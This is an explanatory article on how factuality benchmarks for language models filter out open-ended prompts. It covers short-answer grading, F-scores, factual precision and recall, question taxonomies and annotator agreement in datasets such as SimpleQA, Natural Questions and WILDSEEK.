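# Filtering open-ended questions out of factuality benchmarks

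## Why a factuality score needs questions with checkable answers

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with a scoring method, that measures how often a language model's statements are true. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, and developers want to measure whether a new model does this less than the old one. Some benchmark builders write their own questions. Others collect prompts that people have typed into chatbots, including many requests for opinions, recommendations and ideas. Nobody can mark an idea for a birthday party true or false, so builders try to remove such prompts before scoring. How much they have to remove depends on which score they want to compute.

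Compare two prompts:

- "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"
- "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?"

The award question comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short questions, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The answer is Michio Sugeno. Given that name, someone who has never heard of the award can mark a response in seconds. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the Tokyo question in *VERIFACT* as an example of a prompt they could not use. One model might list ten sushi counters and another ten restaurants of other kinds. Both lists could be good, and a marker would have no reference answer to check them against.

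Sugeno's name is the reference answer: the answer that the builders fix in advance, and against which somebody marks the response. That somebody is the grader. It can be a person, but in most current benchmarks it is a second language model. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the usual arrangement as

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reference answer, $c$ the candidate answer from the model under test, and $v$ the grader's verdict. The grader's job here is easy because $r$ does most of the work: comparing two names takes far less knowledge than finding the right one. Without $r$, the grader would have to know who won the award, which is the very ability that the benchmark tests.

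### Marking short answers

SimpleQA's grader gives each response one of three grades. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if the contradiction is hedged. Anything else, such as "I don't know", is graded as not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

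Two fractions come out of these grades. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $A$ the number that the model attempted, and $C$ the number that it got right:

$$\text{overall correct} = \frac{C}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{correct given attempted} = \frac{C}{A}$$

The F-score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies nicely:

$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{N}{C} + \frac{A}{C}} = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its overall correct is 60/100 = 0.60, and its correct given attempted is 60/80 = 0.75. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, 120/180 or about 0.67, which is closer to the smaller number. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would have a perfect correct given attempted but an F-score of only 0.02.

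Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing. If the model in the example guesses at one of the 20 questions it skipped, with probability $p$ of being right, its expected F-score becomes $2(60 + p)/181$, which is higher than 120/180 whenever $p$ is above one third. In general, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of success exceeds half the current F-score, so a weak model should guess at nearly everything. Wei and colleagues suggest penalizing wrong answers instead. A correct answer adds 1 point, a question not attempted adds 0, and a wrong answer subtracts a fixed amount. With a penalty of 1, the example model averages (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. With a penalty of 9, a model needs at least 90% of its attempts to be right to avoid a negative score, and the example model averages −1.20. The choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, though.

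A model may decline a large share of the questions. The research group Epoch AI reports its own runs of a cleaned-up SimpleQA on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given them without added instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added an instruction to each question telling the model to treat it as a guessing game. The average share of questions declined then fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI also reports the overall share correct instead of the F-score because it is easier to interpret. The two scores are equal when a model attempts every question, because $A$ then equals $N$.

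All these variants count verdicts, and a verdict requires one agreed answer. That answer can be a range instead of an exact string, because everyone can tell what falls inside the range. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the paper behind the cleaned-up version, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a grader mark the same responses ten times and looked for those whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were one recurring cause of disagreement. For a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour, the reference answer was 200, and a model had worked out 180 from a rate of three a minute. To address this, Haas and colleagues added ranges to the reference answers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the grader now accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

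Graders can mark correct answers wrong when the reference list leaves them out. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared several kinds of grading with human judgments of whether answers were factually correct. In one test, exact string matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Language-model graders that saw only the reference answers did much better, but most of their errors were also wrong rejections. Over 624 answers, they wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the reference list was incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is good evidence that it's wrong only if the list is complete.

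A checkable answer is easy to supply for a question about an award with one winner, but practically impossible for a task with many acceptable outputs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a language-model grader saw while it looked for errors. A reference helped on single-answer questions but not on news summaries, where the reference was correct but was only one of many acceptable summaries. A grader with the reference summary but no article had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, against 0.565 for a grader that saw only the text under review. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that a grader flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance.) Placing the reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added to the grader's error reports.

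### Factual precision

Plenty of useful responses are longer than a name or a date. A biography of a few hundred words may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, and calling the whole thing "incorrect" throws away most of the information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore broke each response into claims, meaning short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked the claims separately. Factual precision is the share that evidence supports:

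$$\text{factual precision}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } K]$$

Here $y$ is the response, $A_y$ is the list of claims in it, $K$ is a source of evidence such as Wikipedia or web search results, and the bracket equals 1 when the evidence supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A biography with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.75. The benchmark's score is the average over responses, excluding those where the model declined to answer. Min and colleagues found that the early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies.

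This formula contains no reference answer. The grader looks for evidence for each claim after the model has responded, so the builder doesn't need to know in advance what a good biography would say. But the score makes sense only if evidence can settle each claim, so it doesn't suit every open-ended prompt. Min and colleagues list this first among their assumptions: whether the source supports a claim must be beyond debate. They chose biographies largely because biographies meet this condition, and they say the method doesn't apply to open-ended or debatable facts. Even biographies contain some subjective claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity's search-based chatbot and found that 5 were subjective, including one about how heroic an actor's achievements would prove to be.

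Extraction methods differ in how they handle such claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, examined an earlier method, SAFE, which extracts more or less everything. From a text about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Search results can settle whether the house is a museum but not whether it is one of the best, and an unsupported claim lowers the score just as a false one does. Song and colleagues argue that this penalizes models unfairly. Their method extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state of affairs in the real world, and skips opinion, advice and fiction.

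The number of verifiable claims in a response varies widely with the prompt. Song and colleagues counted about 2.1 per sentence in biographies written by GPT-4, 0.9 in its responses to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared from their own conversations, and 0.03 in its creative stories. A factual precision score for a short story would therefore rest on about one claim in every 33 sentences.

Searches also often fail to settle whether a verifiable claim is true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 of the extracted claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of them and contradicted under 3%. It was inconclusive for the remaining 42%, which the metric counts as unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of training methods, reports the same problem, that a true claim gets the same label as a false one when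 the search finds no support for it. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the methods. In the paper's audit of 300 claims, counting only those on which two human annotators agreed, the metric was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Factual precision therefore tends to come out too low, by an amount that depends on the evidence source. These problems arise even with questions that everyone would call factual, and opinion makes them worse.

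### Factual recall

A model can get perfect factual precision by saying very little. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question asking why English is not the official language of the United States even though the government writes its documents in English. Llama 3.1-70B replied that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no official language at the federal level. The response didn't explain why, but its precision was 100% because every claim in it had support.

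Factual recall is the score that catches this. It starts from a reference fact set, a list of the true facts that a full answer should contain, and measures how much of the list the response covers:

$$\text{factual recall}(y) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{1}[f \text{ is covered by } y]$$

$F$ is the reference fact set for the prompt, and $|F|$ is the number of facts in it. For the question about English, $F$ included the points that an official language could seem exclusionary in a nation of immigrants and that civil rights concerns had created political resistance. The response mentioned neither, and its recall was 34%.

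The denominator for precision comes from the model's response, but the benchmark's builder has to supply the denominator for recall before scoring starts. For prompts from real chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues asked four strong language models to answer, extracted the claims, and kept those that web evidence supported. For prompts from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, they extracted facts from several highly rated human answers. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instead retrieved pages relevant to the prompt, extracted the facts, merged duplicates, and had a language model rate each fact's importance so that they could keep the ones a response ought to include.

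None of these lists is strictly complete, and the score depends on what they include. Mistral-123B, which contributed nothing to the lists, had a recall of 67% on the prompts whose facts came from other language models and 17% on the prompts whose facts came from Reddit users. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to human answers being far more diverse, though the prompts also differ, so the lists don't account for all of it. They also warn that any relevant fact missing from the list leads to an underestimate of recall. Jafari and colleagues report that models generally do better on precision than on recall, but their results show that this depends heavily on the prompts. GPT-4o mini had 33% precision and 7% recall on one set, and 39% precision and 43% recall on another.

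An imperfect list can still be usable. The reasons why the United States had no official language are limited in number, and historians broadly agree on the main ones, so a builder who collects several good answers will find the same points recurring and can roughly complete the list. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes questions for which even a roughly complete list isn't possible. For example, a good answer to the question of which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient names enough of them, but no particular dish is required, and two answers with different dishes can be equally good. A fixed checklist would mark down at least one of them for omitting dishes it didn't need. Chen and colleagues instead credit any answer that names enough items from a pool, and other metrics replace the list with a target number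 of facts, but neither approach measures factual recall as defined above.

### The Tokyo question under each score

Suppose a model answers the Tokyo question with ten restaurants and makes four claims about each: its address, its cuisine, its chef's name, and that it is one of the ten best in the city. The answer then contains 40 claims.

Short-answer marking fails on an open-ended question because there's no reference answer. A benchmark builder could borrow one, say from a newspaper's ranking, but the grader would then mark a response wrong whenever it differed from that ranking, and the score would measure agreement with a critic's taste. The ranking would be a legitimate reference answer if the prompt named the newspaper and the year, but that's a different question from the one the user typed.

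Recall fails because it divides by the number of facts in the reference set, and the question doesn't determine that number. If the reference set is the newspaper's ten restaurants, an excellent response that names ten others scores 0. If it is every restaurant that a sensible person might put in the top ten, and there are 200 of those, the best possible ten-restaurant response covers 10 of 200 and scores 0.05. Liu and colleagues call it infeasible to compile a complete set of knowledge for prompts like this one, so they used a language model to filter them out.

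Factual precision is easier to score. A grader can check the 30 claims about addresses, cuisines and chefs, but not the ten claims that a restaurant is among the best. If all 30 checkable claims are true, the same answer scores 30/40 = 0.75 with a method that extracts every claim and 30/30 = 1.00 with a method that skips opinions.

The score of 1.00 is also somewhat suspect, because a model that listed ten mediocre noodle shops with correct addresses would get it too. True claims raise factual precision whether or not they answer the question, and this distorts scores even on ordinary factual prompts. When Amatya and colleagues stopped crediting claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, precision for the methods that gave long responses fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of more varied instructions. They regard these drops as upper bounds, since the relevance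 filter also removed some relevant claims. On the Tokyo question, the grader has to skip the one part of the response that addresses what the user wanted to know. The rest is a fair test of whether the model invents addresses, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how well the model answered the question.

Without a reference answer, or a list that could stand in for one, a benchmark can't use short-answer marking or measure factual recall, but it can still partly measure factual precision. A prompt can therefore be unsuitable for one benchmark and fine for another. "Tell me a bio of" somebody has no single correct response and would be useless in SimpleQA, yet Min and colleagues built their entire evaluation on it. Liu and colleagues cite the Tokyo question as an example of what they found in FactBench, an earlier collection of prompts from real conversations that has no reference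 facts. The question became a problem when they wanted to measure recall on the same prompts.

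## Which prompts have no reference answer

People often call prompts like the Tokyo question "open-ended". The word runs together three properties: how long a good answer is, how many answers are right, and whether being right depends on taste. They come apart in these examples:

- "Why is the sky blue?"
- "Name a prime number above 100."
- "What is the best city to live in?"

A good answer to "Why is the sky blue?" takes a few sentences. Sunlight contains all the colors, air molecules scatter blue light much more than red, and some of the scattered light reaches the eye from every part of the sky. Physicists agree on these points, so a benchmark builder can use them as a reference fact set and measure recall against it.

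A question that asks for a prime number has infinitely many right answers. A grader with 101 as the reference answer would wrongly reject 103, but the benchmark's builder can replace the reference answer with a test for whether the number is prime. For example, a whole number between 101 and 120 is prime unless it is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so 107 is right and 111, which is 3 × 37, is wrong.

The city question has no single reference answer, because people want different things from a city. "Lisbon" and "Vancouver" are both good answers, and no test could settle which is better. But one word is enough to answer it, as with a SimpleQA question, so a filter that removed every prompt with a long answer would keep it. The same filter would discard the sky question, which a benchmark can score.

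Published definitions of "open-ended" rely on different properties. In *Controllable Open-ended Question Generation with A New Question Type Ontology*, Cao and Wang (2021) define open-ended questions by answer length, as those that people typically answer in several sentences. When they collected questions from Reddit and Yahoo Answers, they dropped those whose answers had fewer than 15 content words. Their ten question types include questions about the definition of a concept or the cause of an event, which evidence can often settle, but also "judgmental" questions, which ask for the answerer's own opinions. The most common type, at 23% of their hand-labelled sample, asks for examples of something and often has many right answers.

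Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) built *Typed-RAG*, a system for answering "non-factoid" questions, which they say lack a definitive answer, such as "Is AI beneficial to society?" But they also count requests for the definition of a concept as non-factoid, and say that these typically need fact-based explanations. Some of these requests, such as "What is photosynthesis?", do have a definitive answer. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 queries from real chatbot conversations in *WILDSEEK*. They treat all information-seeking queries as open-ended, even "What is the capital of France?", and then divide them by the kind of response they need. Anyone building a benchmark from an existing set of "open-ended" questions should check how the dataset's creators defined the term.

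### The prompts that builders remove

The table below lists the usual candidates for removal. The examples about protein and weddings are real queries from WILDSEEK.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Scores it defeats | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent | "Foods high in protein" | Short-answer marking, recall | Hundreds of foods qualify, and a good response needn't list them all |
| Opinion-seeking | "Does having a courthouse wedding before the ceremony make the ceremony less special?" | Short-answer marking, recall, most of precision | Evidence can't settle the main claim |
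| Hypothetical or predictive | "Who will win the next World Cup?" | All three | The evidence doesn't exist yet |
| Ambiguous | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Short-answer marking, recall | Tbilisi and Atlanta are both right |
| Time-sensitive | "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" | Short-answer marking, recall | The reference goes out of date |
| False premise | "When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | Short-answer marking | No date is right |
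| No known answer | "What was Cleopatra's favorite song?" | Short-answer marking, recall | No record survives |
| Creative or task request | "Write a story about a dragon" | All three | The response makes almost no claims about the real world |
| Not a question | "Thank you!" | All three | There is nothing to answer |

Some of these prompts are easy to repair. "What is the capital of the US state of Georgia?" has one answer, and so does a question about who was prime minister of Japan on a particular date. The reference answer to the Einstein question can be the correction that he won the prize for explaining the photoelectric effect. The reference answer to the Cleopatra question can be that nobody knows, though a model that declined every question would then get this one right. A prediction question has a reference answer once the event has happened. But a benchmark builder can't repair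 a divergent or opinion-seeking prompt without changing what the user asked.

The wording of a prompt is an unreliable guide to which row it belongs in. Before looking at open-endedness, Ceron and colleagues sorted English prompts by whether the user wanted information, written content, code, or nothing clear, and put prompts in other languages in a separate category. Their guidelines count "How do you say hello in Chinese?" as written content because it asks for a translation. A benchmark builder who dropped all writing tasks would lose this prompt, even though it has a short, checkable answer. The guidelines group "Would you like to help me?" with greetings because it contains no request, even though it is phrased as a question.

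A factuality benchmark built from chat logs would need many prompts removed. Across four collections of conversations, information-seeking prompts made up 40% of user turns on average. People labelled some of these prompts by hand, mostly ones about sensitive subjects such as health and money, and classed 38% as "factoid", meaning that a single verifiable source could answer them. If that share held for other subjects, only about 15% of all user turns would be factoid questions.

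### Where the distinction comes from

The word "divergent" comes from psychology, where the American psychologist J. P. Guilford in the 1950s distinguished convergent production, or finding the one solution to a problem, from divergent production, or coming up with many. According to New World Encyclopedia's *J. P. Guilford*, he believed that standard intelligence tests suited convergent thinkers better. Those tests are graded with an answer key, which works for a multiplication problem but not for a list of uses for a brick. Guilford devised separate tests for creative people, and counted originality and the ability to work out an idea in detail among the components of divergent thinking.

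Guilford treated evaluation, the judging of ideas, as a separate operation. In the 1960s the education researchers James Gallagher and Mary Jane Aschner applied his scheme to the classroom, sorting what teachers and pupils said into routine talk, memory, convergent thinking, divergent thinking and evaluation. In their scheme, the city question would count as evaluation and a request for uses for a brick as divergent thinking. Liu and colleagues' "divergent" questions combine the two, as in the Tokyo question, which asks for both a list and a judgment. The older scheme is more precise here, but it classifies how people think, not how their answers can be marked. One pupil may remember why the sky is blue and another may have to work it out, but both can be marked against the same reference answer.

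Researchers who studied question-and-answer websites instead distinguished informational questions, which people ask to learn something, from conversational questions, which people ask to start a conversation. *Facts or friends?* (Harper, Moy and Konstan, 2009) made this distinction using samples from three sites. Its automatic classifier was 89.7% accurate, according to the later *Subjective versus Objective Questions*. *Identifying informational vs. conversational questions on community question answering archives* (Guy, Makarenkov and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiments on a much larger set of questions from Yahoo Answers.

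This distinction would help a builder remove chatter, but it concerns the asker's intent rather than whether a reference answer exists. Someone who asks which laptop to buy wants information, yet the question has no reference answer. A grader could still mark replies to a question about how many moons Jupiter has, even though someone might ask it just to start a conversation.

Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy*, came closer to what a benchmark needs, because they classified questions by what the answer should contain. They first tried an existing theoretical taxonomy, but their study coordinators agreed extremely poorly on how to apply it, even after several rounds of discussion. So they drafted their own from earlier research and specialized websites, and refined it on 800 questions, by which point no new categories were appearing. It has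 six:

| Category | Example | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "How can I change the link colour in Elementor?" | Steps to follow |
| Reason | "Why are my Peace Lily flowers turning brown?" | Reasons, with evidence |
| Evidence-based | "What are the benefits of topically applying Vitamin E?" | A factual description, as in an encyclopedia |
| Comparison | "How are organic vegetable seeds better than regular seeds?" | The main differences or similarities |
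| Experience | "Where is the best Italian restaurant in [a town]?" | Pros and cons from people's experience |
| Debate | "Does god exist?" | Differing opinions and the arguments for and against them |

Evidence-based questions and many questions about reasons and instructions are good candidates for a reference fact set. Experience and debate questions mostly are not. The Tokyo question is an experience question. A comparison question may be a good candidate if the user wants to know how two things differ, but is less likely to be one if the user wants to know which is better.

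Even so, the category alone doesn't determine whether a benchmark can score a question. The question about organic seeds assumes that they are better. In a study where twelve participants wrote questions and answered each other's, one replied that there was no real difference and that it was mostly marketing. The asker rated this reply useless but gave the top rating to a search result that reached much the same conclusion, that good seeds from organic and conventional farms grow equally well. The search result explained more, and it opened with the words "Organic Seeds Are More Robust". A benchmark builder who used such ratings to choose reference answers would be selecting for something other than correctness.

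The participants also rated how hard it would be for a person to find a useful answer to their questions, from 0 (very likely to succeed) to 2 (unlikely). Factoid questions averaged 0.02, evidence-based questions 0.15, questions about experience 0.50, questions about reasons 0.54 and debate questions 1.00. Each average covers only 48 questions, so the small difference between experience and reason questions means little, but participants evidently didn't think a "why" question with a settled answer was much easier than a request for a restaurant recommendation.

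How much a builder has to remove depends heavily on where the prompts come from. Bolotova and colleagues trained a classifier on their categories and ran it on several existing datasets. Of about a million Bing search queries, 55% were factoid, 35% were evidence-based, and about 1% were experience or debate questions. In a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", 46% of questions asked for reasons, the largest group, and under 6% were factoid. A filter that kept only factoid questions would discard nearly everything from the forum, including many questions that historians or scientists could answer definitively.

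### How well people agree on the line

Suppose a builder settles on a definition and asks several people to apply it. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Fleiss' kappa is the version for more than two annotators. Its $P_o$ is the share of annotator pairs who gave a question the same label, averaged over all questions, and its $P_e$ is based on how often each label occurs overall.

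The correction matters because chance agreement can be high. If 90% of all labels are "factoid" and 10% are "analytical", two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of questions, so an observed agreement of 82% would give a kappa of 0.

Ceron and colleagues hired three annotators to label queries as factoid or analytical. The annotators first practiced on 134 queries and discussed where they had departed from the researchers' labels. They worked from two rules for borderline cases:

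- If a single verifiable fact or a concise description would answer the query, it is factoid. If the answer takes reasoning, several steps, interpretation or judgment, the query is analytical.
- Requests for instructions, predictions or personal advice are always analytical.

All three then labelled the same 990 queries, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62. In the finished dataset, 62% of queries are analytical and 38% factoid, so chance agreement is about $0.62^2 + 0.38^2 = 0.53$. A kappa of 0.62 then means that observed agreement was about $0.53 + 0.62 \times 0.47 = 0.82$. Agreement was also 82% in the previous example, but here it is far above the 53% expected by chance.

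The annotators split on roughly one query in four. With three annotators and two labels, either all three agree or one is outvoted, so if a share $u$ of the queries were unanimous, average pairwise agreement would be $u + (1-u)/3$. Setting this to 0.82 gives $u = 0.73$. These figures can't be exact, because Ceron and colleagues report 46 queries with no majority label. Three votes on two labels always produce a majority, so the annotators must sometimes have skipped a query or marked it some other way.

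People can reasonably disagree about how to apply the rules. A concise description would answer "Why is the sky blue?", which makes it factoid, but the guidelines also list "why" as a typical sign of an analytical query. "How do I calculate the VAT of a shopping list in the Philippines?" asks for instructions and should be analytical under the second rule. The paper instead gives it as an example of a factoid query, presumably because the answer is a tax rate and a multiplication.

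People find it easier to agree on a query's topic. When three annotators in the same project sorted 200 queries by subject, their kappa was 0.72, and it rose to 0.82 after they discussed their disagreements for an hour. For health queries, it was 0.91 even before the discussion. Some of the rise may have come from annotators persuading each other about particular queries, so it may not carry over to new ones.

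Other studies of question types have found similar agreement, though their kappas aren't strictly comparable because the number of categories differs. Bolotova and colleagues had at least three crowdworkers label each of 1,000 questions with one of the six categories or "other", and the kappa was 0.54. Cao and Wang report a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, of 0.67 for their ten types.

Annotators barely agree when they have no shared scheme. Bolotova and colleagues asked other workers to group sets of questions by type or by form of answer, without supplying categories, and kappa fell to 0.05. This was partly because the workers made finer groups, averaging 5.5 for every eight questions where the taxonomy had 3.6. So a benchmark builder can't just tell annotators to remove the open-ended questions and expect them to remove the same ones.

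Annotators agree more when categories are better defined, even if the categories are detailed. *An Intent Taxonomy for Questions Asked in Web Search* (Cambazoglu, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2021) reports that assessors agreed more on its detailed categories than on those of a commonly used, less detailed taxonomy. It may therefore help to ask annotators separately how many right answers a question has and whether the answer depends on taste, instead of asking only whether the question is open-ended. Collecting several votes per question also helps. Bolotova and colleagues hid 154 pairs of paraphrased questions among the others, and only 4 pairs received inconsistent labels.

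Most of WILDSEEK's labels come from a single annotator. All three annotators labeled the same 990 queries, then divided up about 2,000 more and worked alone. If one of the three is outvoted on 27% of queries, each is outvoted on about 9% on average. At that rate, the other two annotators would have overruled about 180 of the 2,000 labels.

Disagreement between annotators also affects a filter trained on their labels. Ceron and colleagues' classifier matched the labels 84% of the time, compared with 62% for always answering "analytical". Two annotators agreed with each other about 82% of the time, so the classifier does about as well as another person would. But it's hard to tell from these labels whether a new classifier is better, because some of the 16% that look like mistakes are probably queries where the label is wrong or either label is defensible. A classifier that scored 95% might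 also just have learned the annotators' habits.

The errors are still large enough to affect a benchmark. The classifier's reported scores imply precision and recall of about 79% on factoid queries. A builder who kept only the queries it calls factoid would keep about one analytical query for every four factoid ones and lose about a fifth of the factoid queries. The lost queries probably aren't a random sample, since a classifier is likely to misclassify the same borderline queries that the annotators disagreed on.

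Even perfect labels of this kind wouldn't identify which questions a particular benchmark can score. WILDSEEK labels "Foods high in protein" a factoid query, but it gives the same label to "Organizations against free speech in the EU", although people disagree about which organizations those are. Ceron and colleagues use the label to decide which responses to check for factuality, claim by claim, and this method works for a list of foods. Someone building a benchmark to measure recall would have to remove the protein query and would want to keep many queries that ask for settled explanations, even though the annotators labeled them analytical.

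## Filtering by human writers and annotators

Benchmark builders can ask people to label existing questions, write new ones under fixed rules, or correct ones written by a language model. All three methods depend on people noticing flaws in the questions. People notice more flaws when they have to find the answer than when they only read the question. Much of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how much searching the annotators do.

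### Labeling real search queries

Google's *Natural Questions* (2019) is a classic example of labeling. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short period. They kept those that fit simple patterns, such as "who", "when" or "where" followed by a verb, which removed most queries that weren't questions. They also required a Wikipedia page among the top five search results.

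About 50 annotators then worked through the remaining questions. An annotator saw only the question at first, and marked it good or bad. A good question seeks facts, and an entity or an explanation can answer it. A bad question has at least one of these faults:

- It is ambiguous.
- It is incomprehensible.
- It depends on a clearly false presupposition.
- It seeks an opinion.
- It is not clearly a request for factual information.

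If the question was good, the annotator opened the Wikipedia page and looked for a passage that answered it, then for a short answer within that passage. The whole task took 80 seconds on average.

Annotators marked 14% of the questions bad and found no answer on the page for another 37%, so the good/bad label removed far fewer questions than the search for an answer did. Of all the questions, 35% had a short answer such as a name, 1% had a yes or no answer, and 13% had only a longer passage. The 14% is not an estimate of how many search queries are unsuitable, because the patterns and the Wikipedia requirement had already removed many unsuitable ones.

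Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked the quality of the answers, but they don't report how often annotators agreed on the good/bad label itself. Four experts reviewed 139 of the longer passages and judged 90% of them correct, including 31% that they called correct but debatable. One debatable passage gave Yuri Gagarin as the answer to who first saw Earth from space. The experts thought this likely, but they weren't certain that his capsule had a window.

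*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) gives the closest thing to an agreement figure. Of the pairs of annotators who had worked on the same question, 78.9% agreed on whether it had an answer. This figure doesn't separate bad questions from good questions whose page held no answer. Answered and unanswered questions are split fairly evenly, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is a little under 0.6, close to the figure for WILDSEEK's factoid label.

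Asai and Choi also re-examined 450 questions for which no annotator had found an answer. They classed 38% as ill-defined, meaning too vague, ambiguous or subjective to have a single answer, and 3% as resting on a false premise. Another 25% were ordinary factoid questions whose answers were on some other page, such as when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. For 8%, the answer was on the page but all the annotators had missed it. The rest needed a longer explanation or evidence from several passages. A benchmark builder who treated "no answer" as a sign of a bad question would therefore often be wrong.

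### What a label misses

A question can look clear and still have two answers. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on November 4, 2001, and reached cinemas on November 16. An annotator who sees only the question has no reason to suspect that there are two dates.

To find out how common this is, Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from an open-domain version of Natural Questions that includes only questions with answers. All of these questions had been labeled good rather than bad. Annotators were asked to find every plausible answer using a search box restricted to Wikipedia. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, so that each rewritten question had only one. For the development and test questions, two annotators worked separately and a third reviewed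 their results.

Of these questions, 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set had several answers. Among 100 of the development items, the most common cause was an unclear reference to an event (39%). For example, a question about when Meredith and Derek marry in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* has two answers, because they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Another 27% were unclear about which property the asker meant, such as whether an episode count includes a bonus episode, and 23% were unclear about which person or thing the asker meant. Only 13% depended on the date of asking.

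One annotator isn't enough to find all of a question's answers, even with a search box. Two annotators' lists of answers agreed with an F-score of only about 61%. In the training set, where one annotator worked alone, the share of questions found to have several answers was lower, at 47%.

"Over half" arguably overstates how many of the original questions are ambiguous, though. Most people who ask when a film came out, for example, probably want the date it reached cinemas. Annotators told to find every plausible answer will tend to find unlikely ones too, and a benchmark that removed every question with more than one such answer would lose many that most readers understand the same way.

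Disagreement between annotators' answers is also an unreliable measure of ambiguity. On the test questions, two annotators gave the same short answer only 49.2% of the time. Min and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguous questions, but the figure counts only exact string matches as agreement. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people answer a question about where blood goes after leaving the right ventricle, they got 11 different correct answers, including "lungs", "the lungs" and "to the lungs". Anyone who filters questions by agreement needs a grader that recognizes these as the same answer.

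### Writing questions to a rule

OpenAI avoided the problem of sorting found questions by paying people, whom it calls AI trainers, to write new ones for SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues gave the trainers five requirements:

- **A single, indisputable answer.** The question has to specify what kind of answer it wants. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could have the answer "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so the trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company". Similarly, "when" had to become "what year" or "what date".
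- **An answer that doesn't change.** A question about who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season. Trainers couldn't just add "as of 2023", which would have made the questions sound contrived.
- **Evidence.** The trainer had to link to a web page that supported the answer.
- **Difficulty.** The trainer graded answers from four OpenAI models. If none of the four was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question.
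- **Answerable by the end of 2023.** This allows a fair comparison between models whose training data ends at different dates.

ChatGPT checked the draft questions for violations such as missing units or multiple answers, and the trainers revised the ones it flagged. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and said whether the question had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. OpenAI dropped the question if the two trainers' answers differed or if the second trainer said no to either.

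The yes/no questions are needed because independent answering can't detect every fault. Two people who name the prime minister of Japan in the same month will agree, even though their answer may be wrong a year later.

To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The answers matched the reference 94.4% of the time, which left 56 mismatches. Reading them by hand gave this breakdown:

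| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
| The grader marked a correct answer wrong | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was at fault | 28 |

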